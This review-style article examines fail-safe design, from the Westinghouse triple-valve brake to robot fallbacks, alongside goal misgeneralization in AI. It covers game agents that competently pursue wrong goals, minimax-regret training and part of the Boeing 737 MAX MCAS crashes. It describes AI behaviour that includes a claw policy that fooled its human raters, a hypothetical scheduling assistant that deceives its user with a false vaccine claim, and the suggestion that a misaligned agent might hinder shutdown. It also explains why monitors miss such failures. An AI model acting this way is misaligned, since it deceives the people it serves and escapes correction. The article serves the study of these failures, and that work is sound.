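# Fail-safe design and graceful degradation when an AI system's goal misgeneralizes

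## What fail-safe design assumes, and what goal misgeneralization is

Fail-safe design means building a machine so that a failure moves it into a state that causes little or no harm. The arm of a railway semaphore signal falls back to "danger" if its cable breaks. The control rods of many nuclear reactors hang from electromagnets, so a power cut drops them into the core and stops the chain reaction. Graceful degradation is a milder version of the idea, in which the machine loses function in small, predictable steps as faults accumulate or conditions worsen, instead of all at once.

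AI developers have borrowed both ideas. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes safe defaults and fail-safe modes as the current emphasis where AI systems interact with people, and lists graceful degradation as an open question.

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system meets a situation unlike those it trained on and stays as skilful as before, but uses its skill for something other than what its makers intended. Engineers developed fail-safe methods for things that break, and here nothing has broken in the ordinary sense, so it matters what those methods assume. A railway brake is a good example of those assumptions.

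### The Westinghouse brake

In the first railway air brakes, a single pipe ran from a tank of compressed air on the locomotive to a brake cylinder under each car. To brake, the driver let air into the pipe. The air pushed a piston in each cylinder, which pressed the brake shoes against the wheels. Westinghouse (1872), in *Improvement in steam-power air-brakes and signals*, explained that if the pipe broke, it could no longer brake the cars behind the break. The pipe held no pressure while the train was running normally, so a break could go unnoticed until the driver needed the brakes.

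The inventor George Westinghouse put a second tank of compressed air on every car. His 1872 design still needed extra devices to respond to an accident. A cord tied to the hose coupling turned a cock when two cars parted, and a stem under the car did the same when it struck the ground after a derailment. *Improvement in steam and air brakes*, his patent of October 1873, describes a "triple valve" that responds to the air pressure itself. Its three valves move together on one stem, in a box that connects the train pipe, the car's own tank, the brake cylinder and the open air.

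To release the brakes, the driver fills the train pipe. The pressure pushes the stem down. Air flows through small holes in the top valve into the car's tank, and a sprung disk over the holes keeps it from flowing back. The bottom valve is now open, so the air in the brake cylinder escapes to the atmosphere. The brakes stay off as long as the pipe holds its pressure.

The pressure drops when the driver opens a cock, a hose bursts, or a car comes loose. The air in the car's tank cannot get back out through the holes, so it pushes up against the top valve and lifts the whole stem. This shuts off the pipe and the outlet to the atmosphere. It also opens the middle valve, so the stored air flows from the tank into the brake cylinder and puts the brakes on.

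Ordinary braking and an accident are the same physical event, a loss of pressure, so every routine stop also tests the emergency response.

A brochure by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) notes that engineers considered the Westinghouse system fail safe because any failure in the brake line, including when a train separates in the middle, brings the train to a stop. Lawmakers later required the same property. The British *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* empowered the Board of Trade to order passenger trains to carry a brake that is "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action". Under the American rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for all train brake systems* (2020), if something breaks the integrity of the train line, "the train shall be stopped". The rule also requires the brake system to monitor the line's integrity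 where the line uses anything besides air. Monitoring makes sense there because a fault may not change the air pressure the way a burst air hose does.

### Safe states, and machines that do not have one

A safe state is a condition in which a system does no harm even though it no longer performs its function. A stopped train is in a safe state. Its passengers will be late, but failed brakes will not cause a collision.

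*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robots, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous. The right response then depends on the task and the robot's body, and might be a controlled retreat, a safe unloading or a handover to a human.

Engineers distinguish fail-stop parts, which halt when they fail, from fail-operational systems, which must keep working through a fault. In a fail-stop design, two processors can run the same calculation in step and shut down as soon as their results differ, even though the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. An aircraft in flight is the standard example of a fail-operational system, because switching everything off at 10,000 metres does not put it in a safe state. Some aircraft systems therefore carry three identical units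 and a circuit that compares them. These systems keep working after a first failure and disconnect only after a second.

A system degrades gracefully if it keeps some of its function when something goes wrong. Most modern cars split the hydraulic circuit of the footbrake diagonally, so a leak in one half still leaves about half the braking power. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives examples such as a lower speed, a smaller workspace or constant supervision. It requires the reduced mode to have an explicit limit on what the robot may do, so merely doing the normal job less well does not count. A fallback is the simpler or more cautious behaviour that a system switches to when something is wrong.

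The term has a slightly different meaning in machine learning. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, uses it for minimizing the drop in a model's performance as its inputs move further from its training data. His survey, which is mostly about image recognition, covers several ways to do this. The model can flag its uncertainty to an operator, give a coarser answer ("flooded land" without the type of land), or retrain on the new data. All of these methods first require the model to detect that its inputs differ from its training data. Dymond reports that models often fail to do this and make wrong predictions with high confidence.

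### Four conditions

There does not seem to be an official list of what fail-safe design requires. Some eighty years after an Act required railway brakes to be fail-safe, Peacock (1968), in *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, wrote for British Rail Research that this quality "has never been precisely defined". The four conditions below are this reference's own summary of the engineering literature, and the railway brake illustrates each of them.

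1. The fault shows itself. A burst hose loses pressure, and pressure is what holds the valve in place, so nobody has to notice the burst.
2. The designers know a safe state. Westinghouse could decide at the drawing board that a train with a broken brake pipe should stop.
3. The system reaches that state without the failed part's cooperation. The air that applies the brakes is already in a tank on each car, and the valve closes that tank off from the broken pipe.
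4. The failed part can do less than before. A torn hose cannot hold pressure, so it cannot release the brakes again.

The fourth condition hardly needs stating for hoses. It will need stating for other things.

The brake does not meet its own conditions perfectly. Some faults produce too weak a signal. A slow leak, for example, may lower the pressure too gradually to trigger an emergency application. The route to the safe state can also fail. The tanks on the cars need time to refill, so a driver who brakes repeatedly on a long descent can deplete them until the brakes no longer hold the train. Engineers look for such gaps with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each part can fail (its failure modes) and what follows.

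Proposals for AI agents (AI systems that act through software tools) follow the same pattern. In *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for such agents, the agent drops to a restricted mode, such as read-only access, when a monitor detects unsafe or anomalous behaviour. In the worked example, a clinical assistant tries to open the records of patients who are not assigned to its clinician, and the controls immediately restrict it and quarantine the route it tried to use. This is a sensible fallback, since the safe state is known and the agent doesn't control the switch to it. But it depends entirely on the first condition, because the agent stays unrestricted until the monitor detects something.

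### Keeping the skill and changing the goal

Suppose a company trains a household robot to take out the rubbish. In every training home, the rubbish is in black bags by the back door. The trainers reward the robot when rubbish reaches the bin, penalize it when anything else does, and never make a mistake. The company then places the robot with a family that is moving house and has packed its winter coats in black bags by the back door. This change is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use.

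If the new house has a gravel path, the robot's wheels may spin until the battery is flat, leaving the coats unharmed. This is capability misgeneralization, in which the system stops acting competently under distribution shift.

The other possibility is that the robot carries the coats around a parked bicycle, down the steps and into the bin, well before the collection lorry arrives. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal other than the intended one even though its training feedback was correct. The robot's goal, "put the black bags by the back door in the bin", is a proxy goal, which matched the intended goal in training but differs from it here.

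Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make the same distinction in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Recent usage is much the same. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes goal misgeneralization as planning that "remains competent but optimizes the wrong objective in novel contexts".

"Goal" is hard to define for a machine, and two groups have tried. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a learning system as a function f with adjustable parameters θ. Training selects parameters that score well on the training data. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two different settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well in training but behave differently afterwards. In the example, θ₁ produces a robot that bins rubbish and θ₂ produces one that bins black bags. Because training scores can't distinguish them, which one the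 company gets depends on chance, such as the random starting values, and on the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some solutions more readily than others.

Shah and colleagues then call the result goal misgeneralization if three things hold in the new situation:

- The system is capable of the intended task. This means that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.
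- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal, in the sense that one can view it as doing that other task well without any further tuning.

They call their definition of capability provisional. It concerns only behaviour, and they make clear that the system need not contain any representation of a goal, or any desire to reach it.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward R. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little of that reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward R′. The paper calls R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

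To make "appears to optimize" exact, they compare two explanations of the system's trajectory τ, the record of what it did. On one explanation the system is an agent that pursues some reward function. On the other it is a mere "device", a policy that is not optimizing anything. The probability of the trajectory under the first explanation is a weighted sum over all candidate reward functions:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R)

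A similar sum over devices gives P(τ | device). If the reward is low and P(τ | agent) is on average greater than P(τ | device), the failure is goal misgeneralization. The robot on the gravel looks like a device, while the robot that steers around the bicycle on its way to the bin is hard to explain as anything but an agent with some goal.

The two definitions disagree if, for example, the robot has no sensor that could distinguish a bag of coats from a bag of rubbish. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is still goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the robot could not have done the intended task in that house. The coats end up in the bin either way, so a safety engineer would probably not care much about the difference.

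Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions easy to meet, because most real tasks require varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Meeting both does not guarantee the failure. Both Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues produced goal misgeneralization in experiments, but Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to display it, so the examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice.

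### When the reward itself is wrong

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with an older problem, reward misspecification. Ngo and colleagues call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match what the designer wants. If the company gives the robot a point for every bag in the bin, the robot may learn to divide one bag of rubbish among five. This can happen without a change of house, because the feedback was already wrong in training. Ngo and colleagues describe a real case in which human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball, and the supervisors rewarded that.

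According to Shah and colleagues, a misspecified reward gives incorrect feedback, while in goal misgeneralization the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Better scoring would fix the bag-splitting, but it wouldn't help with the coats, because the trainers' scoring was already correct. They would have needed training homes where some bags held something other than rubbish.

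It can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked about shoplifting. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. Perhaps the training contained few harmful questions, and the model learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault.

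A fail-safe mechanism has to deal with what a machine is doing, however it was trained. This report therefore uses a wider term, redirected function, for any failure in which a system's abilities stay intact but serve the wrong end, whatever the cause. Goal misgeneralization is one kind, and the bag-splitting robot is an example of another. The term also covers a flight-control program that does exactly what its programmers wrote but acts on a false sensor reading, even though nobody trained it.

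### The argument

With these terms, one can state the case against relying on fail-safe design in five steps.

1. Fail-safe design relies on the four conditions.
2. A system that keeps its skill and changes its aim can break the first condition, because its behaviour looks like normal operation and no fault shows itself.
3. It can break the third condition, because the part that has gone wrong may be the part that would have to stop the system or call for help.
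4. It can break the fourth condition, because the failed part can do as much as before.
5. So designs that rely on these conditions do not protect against such a system.

Step 2 fits the rubbish robot well. Its log would show a morning of successful deliveries. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes a related difficulty with agents that carry familiar habits into unfamiliar situations. Their plans can look coherent after the assumptions behind them have stopped holding, which makes the failure hard to catch early. Still, a monitor can catch a forbidden act without information about the system's goal. The monitor in *AGENTSAFE* would restrict an agent that opened the wrong patient's records, however competently it did so. An agent that misuses records it has permission to open is harder to catch.

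For step 3, Shah and colleagues offer a hypothetical example. A scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic has learned to book restaurants for its user, Alice. During the pandemic she asks for a video call instead, and the assistant talks her out of it with a false claim about vaccines. Alice knows what the safe option is, but she can only get it through the assistant, which is the part that has failed. Whether a user has another way to reach the safe option depends on how the system is built. Westinghouse put a valve between the hose and the tank so that the hose could not interfere with the tank, and an equivalent valve in an AI system would be consistent with the definition of goal misgeneralization.

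Langosco and colleagues give the main reason for step 4. A system that capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas a capability failure risks only accidents due to incompetence. Those accidents can still be serious. Ngo and colleagues extend this point to a system that plans ahead using two learned models, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the predicted results. Whereas a better hose only improves a train, better predictions can make matters worse if the scoring is biased, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong result.

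The argument does not affect the second condition. Standing still is a safe state for a robot holding a bag of coats, and the designers could have known that in advance.

Step 5, that the designs do not protect against such a system, also does not strictly follow from steps 2 to 4. Those steps establish only that such a system *can* break the conditions. It follows that nobody can count on the protection without first checking which conditions still hold for the system in question.

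## Game-playing agents that kept their skill and pursued the wrong goal

The robot with the bags of coats is hypothetical, but researchers have observed real agents doing the same sort of thing. Most of these cases come from small video games, where researchers can easily change one feature of the world, run the agent many times and count what happens. Two experiments from 2022 are still the standard examples. In one, the same agent failed both through incompetence and through competent pursuit of the wrong goal, so we can compare the damage from each.

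### A guide who goes the wrong way

The agent in that experiment, MEDAL-ADR, moves around a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a particular order, but it isn't told the order, which changes between episodes. It gets a reward for entering the correct next sphere and a penalty for entering a wrong one.

An agent alone in this world would have to find the order by trial and error and be penalized for its mistakes. But in training it was sometimes accompanied by a scripted "expert" bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and could disappear partway through an episode. The agent was rewarded only for its own visits, not for staying near the bot, although a separate part of the training had it predict the bot's position. It learned to follow the bot, remember the order, and carry on alone after the bot left. With the expert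 present, it usually got the order right on the first try.

Shah and colleagues then tested two alternatives to the expert: a bot that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The bots now stayed for the whole episode, and each pairing was run with 100 random seeds. The agent followed the anti-expert around the obstacles from one wrong sphere to another, and accumulated enough penalties to score far worse than a random policy would have.

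Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They report that doing nothing or acting at random in this game usually ends with a score of 0 or 1, while competently following the anti-expert ends well below zero. In engineering terms, the agent with the flipped view failed safe, although nobody had designed it to, because it lost its function and stayed roughly in place. The agent that followed the anti-expert kept its full ability, so nothing limited how many points it lost.

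This result complicates the claim that such a failure does not show itself. The agent receives its past rewards as part of its input, so it got evidence of the problem with every wrong sphere. It was meant to follow the bot at first, register the penalty, and then start exploring. Training had never made that necessary, because the partner there was always right. A simple counter outside the agent that halted it after three penalties in a row would have kept the loss small. But that counter needs a running score, which most systems don't have once they leave training.

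The experiment is better evidence than most of its kind because Shah and colleagues did not build the agent to fail. Another team had trained it for research on learning by imitation, and a member of that team alerted them to the behaviour. But Shah and colleagues chose the worst possible guide for the test, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how much the agent would have lost by following an ordinary bad guide.

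### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. When they then put the coin at random reachable places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

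The agent still picked up plenty of coins because they were in its way. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested their own agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the small difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. So an agent can succeed at the intended task more than half the time without aiming at it. The success rate would not have revealed this without the crude program for comparison.

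Langosco and colleagues count two kinds of failure separately. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In a goal failure, it misses the coin but reaches the end. They count capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is typically at the end, and goal failures on the levels with randomly placed coins. Because the two rates come from different levels, they don't show what a safety engineer would want to know, which is what share of failures in new conditions stop the machine and what share leave it running towards something else. The goal failures are still evidence of skill, since an agent can't reach the end of a level by moving at random.

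They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal failures, and moving it in more levels reduced them further. Shah and colleagues found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization, and describes the agent as heading for the coin's original location. A further test by Langosco and colleagues suggests that the agent's goal was slightly different. They made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, past the place where the coin had always been.

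The agent has an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it, so the actor and the critic had learned two different wrong goals. This matters for any monitor that relies on the agent's internals. The critic's estimate is the closest thing this agent has to a measure of how well it is doing, and it was high just when the agent had missed the coin.

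### Testing for an agent with a goal

Langosco and colleagues tried their agent-or-device test, which compares how well a goal and a fixed policy explain behaviour, in a 20-by-20 grid. The agent explanations each had the goal of reaching a particular square, with one goal for every accessible square. The device explanations were fixed rules that choose a move based on the type of cell directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). Both kinds of explanation allowed for some random moves.

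They then generated four kinds of path and calculated how well each side explains them. The table gives the negative log probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Path | Explained as an agent | Explained as a device | Probability that it is an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To the goal, in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the goal's old place, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
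| Random wandering, away from a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A direct path to any square is easy to explain by supposing that the square is the target, but no target explains the wandering well. The method sorts all four cases correctly, but only in a very small world with paths that the researchers generated for the test. Langosco and colleagues concede that sensible prior probabilities for goals are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun they took a less formal approach, proposing the goal "move right" and looking for tests that would distinguish it from the alternatives.

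The agent that goes to the wrong square gets the same score, 0.9999, as the agents that go to the right one. Both kinds of agent behave purposefully, so a monitor that checks for erratic movement would flag neither. Only the low reward distinguishes the failure from normal operation.

Later definitions are more precise. Armstrong and colleagues require that a single wrong reward R′ account for the agent's behaviour throughout. In training, maximizing R′ and maximizing the intended reward R produce about the same behaviour, and the agent behaves that way. In the new environment, they produce different behaviour, and the agent acts as if maximizing R′. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals cannot be told apart by behaviour in training but can be elsewhere.

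### Whether the competent failure is worse

The view that competent failure is the more dangerous kind predates both experiments. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called a failure "benign" if a system performs badly because it can't handle a new situation, and "malign" if it competently pursues an unintended goal. Benign failures can still do harm, as a confused autopilot can kill people. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) built on this distinction by giving robustness, or how well a system keeps working when conditions change, two axes instead of the usual one, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment".

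When skill and goal are separate axes, more robustness isn't always better, because robust skill is good only if the goal is equally robust. Mikulik suggests that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in new situations to competent pursuit of the wrong objective, and adds that a sufficiently capable agent with the wrong objective might hinder attempts to shut it down. Railway engineers made a similar choice when they preferred a train that stops to one that carries on with a broken brake pipe. In the imitation game, the flipped view happened to confuse the agent in this way, and the score was better as a result.

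This is also why ordinary improvements may not help, as in the case Ngo and colleagues describe, where a planner predicts outcomes well but scores them with a bias. MEDAL-ADR may not plan ahead, but greater skill could hurt it too, because a more agile agent would have followed the anti-expert more closely and been penalized sooner.

An agent's skill can also lead to the failure. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid games, an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy them. They trained one agent on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always around and shields are worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields, which left it with fewer apples. A less skilled agent would rarely have destroyed all the monsters, so it would rarely have had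 the chance to make this mistake.

Another game rewards an agent for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. The agent never stops learning, so training and use are not separate phases. At first it was so bad at chopping that getting better always increased its reward. As it improved, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could never recover.

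But the ranking does not hold in CoinRun, where an agent never loses points. An agent that gets stuck at the start scores zero, while one that runs to the right gets the coin in more than half the levels in Armstrong and colleagues' test, so the competent failure does better. The competent failure is worse if the world contains states worse than standing still and the wrong goal leads towards them. The imitation game meets both conditions, because it has penalties and the partner always went to the wrong sphere. Langosco and colleagues say that a capable agent can reach arbitrarily bad states, but the theorem about proxies they cite, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, also depends on certain conditions. Roads and kitchens certainly contain states worse than standing still, but whether a particular wrong goal leads to them has to be worked out case by case.

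### Whether behaviour divides into skill and goal

This all assumes that we can tell from a system's behavior which part is skill and which part is goal. A commenter on Mikulik's post doubted this and asked for a capability failure that isn't also a failure of the objective. Someone suggested an image classifier that mislabels a picture. The commenter replied that if the objective is "classify pandas accurately", the mislabeling looks like a failure of the objective too.

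A more persuasive example was a robot that plans by searching through possible movements. Its designers write the reward function, so its objective is known, but in a new setting the search is too weak to find a good path. The commenter who offered this example then stated the objection in its strongest form. If an observer assumes the robot plans perfectly and infers its reward from its behaviour, the inferred reward will differ from the one the designers wrote. A robot stuck behind a table will seem to value being there. When an agent's planning is flawed, there does not seem to be a principled way to separate what it can do from what it is trying to do. The commenter asked why, then, two axes for capability and goals are better than one.

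The reply was that the underlying theoretical result is narrower than it sounds. It shows that observed behaviour cannot separate capability failures from alignment failures *without additional assumptions*, but in practice more information is usually available. People can often tell when someone else has failed through incompetence. Researchers can also intervene on a trained model, for example by fine-tuning it briefly or changing its prompt, to see whether it had the missing ability all along. The distinction matters, according to the reply, because capability failures might go away as systems grow, while alignment failures might get worse.

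The games mostly support this reply. Researchers could not tell from ordinary CoinRun levels whether the agent had learned to move right or to move to the wall, but they could once the wall was made permeable. Still, some behaviour remains hard to classify. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, which looks like a wrong goal. But occasionally it tried to reach the key symbols in the corner of the screen that show its inventory, and spent the rest of the episode trying. It may have been pursuing keys as a goal, or it may have misunderstood the display.

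The imitation experiment is open to a similar objection. Shah and colleagues' definition requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They list its capabilities as crossing the environment and imitating another agent. The intended behaviour also requires the agent to abandon a misleading partner and find the order for itself, which they do not list. A sceptic could therefore call this a capability failure, arguing that the agent never learned to explore well enough and could only follow.

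Research on agents that plan by setting themselves intermediate targets has also found that failures of skill and failures of goal are connected. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the distinction a sensible abstraction for describing behaviour, but argues that teaching the agent to recognize targets it can't reach reduces both kinds of failure. Estimating whether and how it could reach a target takes skill, and an agent that does this better is also less likely to favour a bad target.

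The exact boundary matters less for fail-safe design than the objection suggests. The agent following the anti-expert kept moving and losing points, whatever we call its failure. An engineer needs to know how much harm the system can still do after it has failed, and can measure that without settling which goal the system was pursuing.

### What a lost score leaves out

The games are poor evidence of how often goals misgeneralize, since the researchers set up many of them to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues suggest a better measurement, varying one at a time the features that happen to stay fixed during training and recording what fraction of these changes produce the failure.

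The harm in these games was also limited to a low score, and the researchers could start another episode after a bad one. The extinct trees came closest to permanent damage, but they were only simulated. The games test only part of the case against fail-safe design. They show that a system can keep its abilities and use them badly while its behaviour looks orderly. But they had no operator trying to intervene and no stop control for the agent to obstruct, so they provide no evidence on whether such a system would interfere with the mechanism meant to stop it.

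### Training that separates the goals

The 2% result suggests that a small change to training, placing a few coins elsewhere, mostly fixes the problem. Extending the shield-gathering agent's training to 100 steps had the same effect, because the agent then encountered worlds without monsters and learned what to do in them. MEDAL-ADR's developers proposed training with a wider range of partners so that the agent would learn when to imitate.

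In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied 108 agents in small mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object of one colour and shape, and in most cases then trained it again on a second object. Afterwards they offered it 276 different pairs of objects, including combinations it had never met. The agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when the second stage didn't reward them.

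In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So a designer can't rely on a rule of thumb about which feature an agent will pick up. Brown and Young's method predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, though so far only for coloured shapes in mazes of 8 by 8 cells. If something like it worked for larger systems, designers could list likely wrong goals in advance, much as engineers list failure modes.

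Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, take a different approach that does not require anyone to guess which wrong goal an agent might learn. They first ask why ordinary training misses the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Call a maze "distinguishing" if the cheese is somewhere else, and let α be the share of such mazes in training. Scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the other mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average score is at most α below that of a perfect mouse.

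Real training never finds a perfect policy, but stops within a small margin ε of the best average score. If the share α of distinguishing mazes in training is no larger than ε, the corner-seeking mouse falls within that margin, and training may stop there. For example, if one training maze in a thousand is distinguishing, ignoring the cheese lowers the average score by at most 0.001. Suppose that after deployment a share β of the mazes is distinguishing, and ignoring the cheese lowers the score by more than C in each. The mouse's average score then falls short of the best by more than βC, which can be nearly the whole achievable score.

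Their alternative is to train against the worst case. The regret of a policy π in a maze θ is the gap between the best possible expected score and the score that the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′

Under the "minimax regret" objective, an adversary chooses the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent is trained to minimize that regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. A perfect policy has zero regret in every maze, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has regret of at most ε on any mixture of mazes, including the mixture it meets after deployment.

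Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid games, varying α, the share of distinguishing levels, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until α reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues had not tried shares below 2% in CoinRun. Evidently, 2% is not enough in every game.

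Training against an adversary usually worked even when distinguishing levels were much rarer. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, every version worked when these made up 1% of levels. The strongest version, which can edit levels as well as replay them and calculates regret exactly by solving each level, worked in all three games at every share above zero. Exact solutions are rarely available outside toy problems, so a practical system has to estimate the best possible score from the agent's scores so far. In the game with keys and chests, that estimate was so poor that the same level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training.

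The guarantee also covers only situations the adversary can produce. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the adversary's edits could create some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in those unusual levels. For the rubbish robot, the designer would need a simulator that can put coats in a black bag and a reward that penalizes throwing them away, and a designer who had thought of both would already have found the problem.

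## The Boeing 737 MAX and what failure analysis covers

The makers of the rubbish robot would have had to think of coats in advance to protect the family's. Safety engineers have formal procedures for this. A common objection to using them on AI is that they are meant to find parts that break or stop, and a system that has learned the wrong goal does neither. The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test of this objection because one of its flight-control functions was working as programmed when two of the aircraft crashed. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

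The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Its failure was a case of redirected function, because MCAS kept its full ability to move part of the aircraft's tail but moved it at the wrong time. The failure was not goal misgeneralization, since MCAS was a fixed rule that learned nothing and had no goal.

### A rule with one sensor

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) is high. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. Certification rules do not allow the control column to get lighter in the pilot's hands as the aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle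 so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that sets the aircraft's trim, or balance between nose up and nose down. It activated when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold, and it turned the stabilizer back once the angle had fallen. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control column. But using the switches also reset MCAS, and if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, it pushed the nose down again.

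The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that swings with the airflow, on each side of the nose. It also has two flight control computers, which alternate from flight to flight. The active computer used only the sensor on its own side, so MCAS relied on a single measurement.

MCAS could originally move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees in one activation. In March 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees at low speed. The stabilizer can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so according to KNKT, two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the limit.

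Boeing also removed an existing protection. On other 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts any electric command that would push the nose down. MCAS had to push the nose down even while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the interruption for as long as MCAS was active.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 28 October 2018 an engineer replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air jet. The new one read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. On the next flight the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and kept going for the rest of the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. After about 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations, the crew used the cutout switches to cut power to the trim motor. They flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabilizer by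 hand.

That crew's written reports left out the stick shaker. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what the flight recorder captured. MCAS moved the stabilizer for ten seconds, the crew trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer again. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes.

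KNKT found that the captain kept control by trimming up after each activation. He then handed the aircraft to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming it needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the error accumulated until the force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

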